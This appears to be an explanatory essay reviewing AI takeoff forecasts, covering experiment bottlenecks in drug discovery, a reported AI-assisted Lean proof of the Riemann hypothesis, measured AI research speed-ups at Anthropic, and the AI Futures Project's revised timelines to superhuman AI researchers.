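Faster thinking alone saves less than a third of the time. Almost all the remaining disagreement is about the experiments. The reduction to a fifth comes from Alexander, who imagined that engineers now rely half on simulation and half on testing, while AIs would rely on testing for only a tenth. If Sevilla's guess of a twofold acceleration applied to this drug, the total would be five years. If thinking took almost no time and construction took as long as before, the AIs could avoid only about a third of the testing in that case.

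Alexander's assumption depends on simulations good enough to replace most laboratory work, and those may require other inventions first. Patel's example was the virtual cell, a computer model of a living cell that biologists hope will speed up the search for cures. A million superintelligences in the 1960s might have wanted one, but they would first have had to develop decades' worth of chip technology to run it. Alexander replied that there is usually more than one way to cure a disease, and that the AIs would look for the one with the fewest obstacles. His example was Ozempic, which came from research on the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. AIs with enough laboratories could examine every biological molecule systematically instead of waiting for someone to study the right lizard.

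That plan puts construction before experiments. Alexander imagined that a year after superintelligence, factories would be producing perhaps 10,000 automated biology laboratories a month. The laboratories would shorten the search for a molecule by testing many candidates at once, but not a trial that has to follow patients for two years to see whether the disease returns. The AIs could avoid that wait only if they found an early sign that reliably predicted the outcome, or if regulators accepted a simulation as proof. Showing that either was trustworthy would require data on patients' actual outcomes.

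### The Riemann hypothesis

Progress in mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking. On Epoch AI's September 2025 podcast, Edelman said she wouldn't be that surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, is about where a function closely connected with the prime numbers equals zero. She expected AI to be especially good at fields in which one person thinks very hard, has little need to interact with the world, and produces an answer that others can check. Sevilla guessed that by 2030 AI would have done most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics, though maybe not the Riemann hypothesis.

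It took 14 months. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that dozens of people compiled the code, several independent programs checked it, and volunteers certified the result a day after its release.

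Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. Aaronson (2026) recalled in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at a dinner the night before had asked him whether it would take several more years. In an earlier attempt, a research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had shown that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's relevant zeros are where Riemann thought they were, up from 41.6%, according to Anthropic.

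The proof is strong evidence that AI can greatly speed up discovery in fields that need mostly thought, but weaker evidence about minds far above the human level. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relayed Quanta Magazine's account that Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated work, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from greater intelligence rather than an expert's direction and a great many attempts. Understanding the proof is also slower than finding it was. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas from the code.

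Yudkowsky concluded more broadly that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. That makes the proof more relevant to takeoff than to robots. An AI company can test a new training method on its own computers, although the test uses scarce chips and may take weeks. A drug also has a definite test, but in the example above it takes two years, compared with one day for the proof. Sevilla had expected AI to solve a famous problem and still thought that robots would hold back growth, so the proof gives him little reason to change his mind about them. He would have more reason if AI took a drug or a machine from first idea to widespread use years sooner than forecasters expected.

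## Measured speed-ups in AI work and the revised forecasts

The forecast behind *AI 2027* relied on asking researchers to imagine having much better colleagues. By 2026, AI was doing enough of the work at AI companies for people to start measuring how much it sped up that work. The results range from almost no speed-up to a fourfold speed-up, partly because the measurements cover different people, tools and kinds of work.

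### Surveys, a study and a private estimate

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project drew on these figures for how much faster people work with AI:

| Source | What it covers | Speed-up | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff survey on Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Coding, among the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool | 1.25 (median) | Too high |
| Anthropic staff survey on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Coding | 4 (geometric mean) | Too high |
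| METR study | Software developers | 1.04 to 1.2 | Too low |
| Private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt | All labour in AI research | 1.7 | Unknown |

Anthropic's two surveys are not directly comparable, because one figure is a median for heavy users and the other is a geometric mean. The choice of average can matter a lot. *wunan's Shortform* quotes a reader of an Anthropic system card (the report that accompanies a new model) in which heavy users gave a median of 2 but a mean above 3, evidently because a few people reported very large gains. Such answers affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary mean, so the use of different averages probably explains only a small part of the rise from 1.25 to 4.

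A bigger problem is that staff may misjudge their own speed. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

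Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead accept that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but argue that the trend can still be informative. Their measure, uplift minus one, is the gain over working without AI. It rose twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. They lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's usual rate of improvement. If staff had always reported twice the real gain, the real gain would still have grown twelvefold. The trend is misleading only if the exaggeration grew. That could easily have happened, since people impressed by a tool that writes whole programs may overestimate the time it saves.

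METR's figures have the opposite bias. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions its new data on software developers as part of an effort to assess how much AI research is speeding up. METR thought the resulting range was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The data also predate the Mythos Preview survey, so better tools may explain some of the gap between 1.2 and 4. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound and settled on 2 for coding in August 2026.

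### From faster coding to faster research

Research speeds up much less than coding does, which Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for in 2025. If coding takes half of a company's staff time and becomes four times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, 100 hours of work would take 62.5 hours. Staff would be 1.6 times as productive. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight and ρ is zero, as in the simplest version of Davidson's formula, research would go about 1.3 times faster.

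Greenblatt's estimate is easier to reconcile with Anthropic's survey than it first appears. If coding takes about 55% of staff time, a fourfold speed-up in coding makes research labour 1.7 times as productive. A 1.2-fold speed-up in coding could produce the same overall gain only if AI helped more with the rest of the job than with coding, which would be surprising. But Greenblatt's figure is private, so outsiders can't check how he reached it.

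People may also use faster coding to write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. A survey of how much more people produce could count these programs at full value, even if they contribute little to the next model.

In June 2026 Epoch AI proposed instead tracking the automation of AI research task by task, using its own list of tasks. This record would show which tasks AI still can't do, and people could check it more easily than a colleague's impression of being four times faster. It would also provide direct evidence on the disagreement over whether an AI researcher needs nearly all the skills of a remote worker.

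The share of tasks that AI can do does not measure how much it speeds up the work. If AI does 90% of the tasks instantly but the other 10% used to take half the total time, the work goes only twice as fast. To forecast takeoff, Epoch would also need to know how long each task takes people and how much of the research depends on it.

### How long takeoff lasts

The project's forecasts of takeoff length start from different milestones, so the numbers are not all directly comparable.

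| Date | Whose forecast | Interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | About 1 year |
| December 2025 | The new model with Lifland's parameters | Automated Coder to superintelligence | 5 years |
| December 2025 | Lifland's overall view | Automated Coder to superintelligence | 2 years |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's overall view | Automated Coder to superintelligence | 1.5 years |
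| Early 2026 | Lifland's overall view | Automated Coder to TED-AI | 1.25 years |

The change from one year to five overstates how much slower the new model is, because it starts from an Automated Coder, which is weaker than a superhuman coder and so further from superintelligence. When the AI Futures Project started both models from the superhuman coder, the new one still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median.

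The model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within one year of the Automated Coder and a 43% chance within three. In his own forecast, Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mostly by increasing the chance of a takeoff lasting between one and three years from 17% to 30%. This fits his main reason for the change, which is that the model leaves out the automation of chipmaking and the wider economy. New factories take time to build, so they would speed up a three-year takeoff much more than a six-month one.

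Lifland thought that undiscovered mistakes in the model would, on balance, mean that real takeoffs are slower than it predicted. For the same reason, he had moved his forecast for the Automated Coder's arrival later. But he gave more weight to factors missing from the model that would speed up takeoff. Kokotajlo broadly agreed and drew a distribution by eye, moving some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. His intuition was still that events would roughly follow the sequence in *AI 2027*, but might take a year or two longer.

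Their adjustments are reasonable, but they are judgements about things the model leaves out, and they account for the whole difference between five years and two. Someone who trusted the model's equations but doubted that AI could soon speed up chip production would have little reason to accept the two-year figure.

Lifland repeated his two-year median in an interview that AXRP released in August 2026 but had recorded months earlier. The interview is evidence of his views in early 2026, because he still gave 2032 as his median for the Automated Coder, a date he had replaced by April, and the project had not yet settled on a name for *AI 2040*. He put the 80th percentile for takeoff at about ten years, possibly a bit more, which means he saw roughly a one-in-five chance that it would take at least that long.

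He also warned against subtracting one median date from another. His median dates were 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2035 for TED-AI, three years apart, but his median time between the two was only 1.25 years, because both forecasts include a minority of very long delays.

In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) used a simpler method, comparing the scenario's predictions with what had happened. It found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted. If everything continued at that rate, the scenario's takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

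By August they estimated that progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the method. But benchmark scores, revenue and data centre construction can be on schedule while research speeds up very little. In the February grading, AI's uplift to research was only about 17% of the scenario's prediction for that point. Stretching the whole scenario's timeline by one factor is therefore a poor way to predict how fast research will go once AI is doing most of it.

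### New estimates of research taste

In the August update, Lifland raised his median estimates for two of the numbers that determine how quickly research speeds itself up. He raised the taste slope, which sets how fast AIs' taste improves as effective compute grows, from 2.1 to 2.3, and the gap between median and top researchers from 3.7 times to 4 times.

He based this on a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, an organisation that tests AIs' research taste. Halstead also drew on it for his own parameters, which he gave for the first time. Kokotajlo left his parameters unchanged because his slope was already higher than theirs. According to Halstead, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary results on tasks whose answers the researchers could verify.

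In the model, m is proportional to the slope times the logarithm of the gap between top and median researchers. The table applies the August values to the December median case, in which m was 0.248 and β was 0.315. It uses the same β and other parameters for all three forecasters, which is a simplification.

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researcher compared with median | Implied m | Each doubling of uplift compared with the last |
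|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 0.25 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 times | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 times | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

On these assumptions, better taste alone is enough to make progress accelerate in Halstead's and Kokotajlo's median cases, but not quite in Lifland's. The three colleagues use the same model but reach different results because two of their estimates differ modestly. The evidence that led them to change their estimates was still unpublished.

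The P-Zero result could shorten takeoff in another way. In the model, the stage between the Automated Coder and the superhuman AI researcher goes faster if AI already has good research taste when coding becomes fully automatic. If Opus 5 really matches experts before that point, companies have less left to do. But a task with a checkable answer leaves out much of what a senior researcher does, such as choosing a direction that will produce results only after several years.

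The retraining delay that the project added in the same update works against these higher estimates of taste, at least in the fastest takeoffs.

### Earlier dates for the Automated Coder

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly revised arrival dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the expected interval between the two milestones changed little.

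The main reason for the revision was faster progress on METR's time-horizon measure, which tracks the length of coding tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take people. Kokotajlo had thought this length doubled every 5.5 months, and he shortened that estimate to four months. He also lowered the task length he expected an Automated Coder to handle, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Neither change shows how quickly research gets harder after coding is automated.

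In August the project added two other ways of forecasting the Automated Coder, one based on AI company revenue and the other on coding uplift. For a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo used only three numbers: a current speed-up of 2, a speed-up of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the speed-up minus 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028.

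The result depends heavily on which of the disputed measurements is used. With Anthropic's survey figure of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the same calculation gives May 2027. With METR's lowest figure, 1.04, and Kokotajlo's doubling time, it gives spring 2030. The three dates do not indicate whether takeoff would then last one year or five.

Kokotajlo found it encouraging that the three methods gave nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without first calculating the results, but the project acknowledged that its members might still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Halstead adjusted the model's forecasts down, from 70% to 60% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% for one by January 2035.

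Part of any difference between the April and August dates could come from the new condition that development goes as fast as technically feasible. The project's earlier documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some members had assumed there wouldn't be any.

### The November revision

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. It measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not how fast its employees worked. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth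 in training compute didn't explain it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times faster. The figure happens to match Greenblatt's but describes a much larger effect. With labour and compute weighted equally and ρ at zero, staff who are 1.7 times as productive make software research only 1.3 times faster. Progress also comes partly from larger training runs, which AI workers don't speed up directly. If software accounts for half of progress, software research must go 2.4 times faster to make overall progress 1.7 times faster, which would require staff nearly six times as productive.

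The result surprised the project's researchers, since in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. AI's effect on research had gone from far behind *AI 2027* in the February grading to five months ahead of it. Such a large swing in nine months suggests that the earlier estimates were poor, the new one is too high, or both. Lifland and his co-authors looked for the flaw in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

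They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

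The first three methods don't account for automation speeding up progress further. The last does, but it gives a later date if the simulations must also show an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, because that implies slower growth than they usually show.

All the forecasters at the project now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone substantially slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028. The revision mainly changes the dates, but it also implies a short interval between the two milestones. For example, a forecaster who gave the first milestone a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance would expect TED-AI by then in two thirds of the cases where the first milestone arrived in time.

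Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, reached a similar conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz thought the revisions went in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He asked whether people should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph.

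METR's estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the basis for the 80%.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of comments begun that year, responded to the report with a different explanation. OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents for that. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so its acceleration might be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. METR itself thought that causes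 other than AI had probably played the larger part in late 2025, but that AI was now the main cause.

If nostalgebraist is right, the objection affects the takeoff forecast more than the arrival date. The project's simplest extrapolation reaches a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 even if progress only continues at its recent rate, whatever caused it. But a one-time gain from a new training method would not be evidence that AI can keep accelerating its own development. Further measurements could help distinguish the explanations, because a compounding effect should keep speeding up Anthropic's progress during 2027, while a one-time gain should leave it at the new, steady rate.

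### What Epoch researchers have forecast

No Epoch researcher appears to have published a median time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. The closest equivalent is Ho's February 2026 estimate of a 15% chance of a very large software gain within a year of full research automation. That estimate starts from a later milestone than Lifland's forecasts and is about software efficiency, so converting it into a takeoff length would require further assumptions.

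In September 2025, Sevilla and Edelman gave no median for takeoff as a whole. In the two Epoch essays from July 2026, Trammell doesn't estimate how long an explosion would take, and Denain and Ho give no probability for a fast one. Erdil more recently gave a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, but he had left Epoch by then, and this isn't a forecast of takeoff length.

None of the current Epoch researchers seems to have revised a takeoff forecast since METR's November report. The gap between Ho's 15% and the AI Futures Project's latest numbers therefore reflects nine months of new evidence as well as a difference of opinion.
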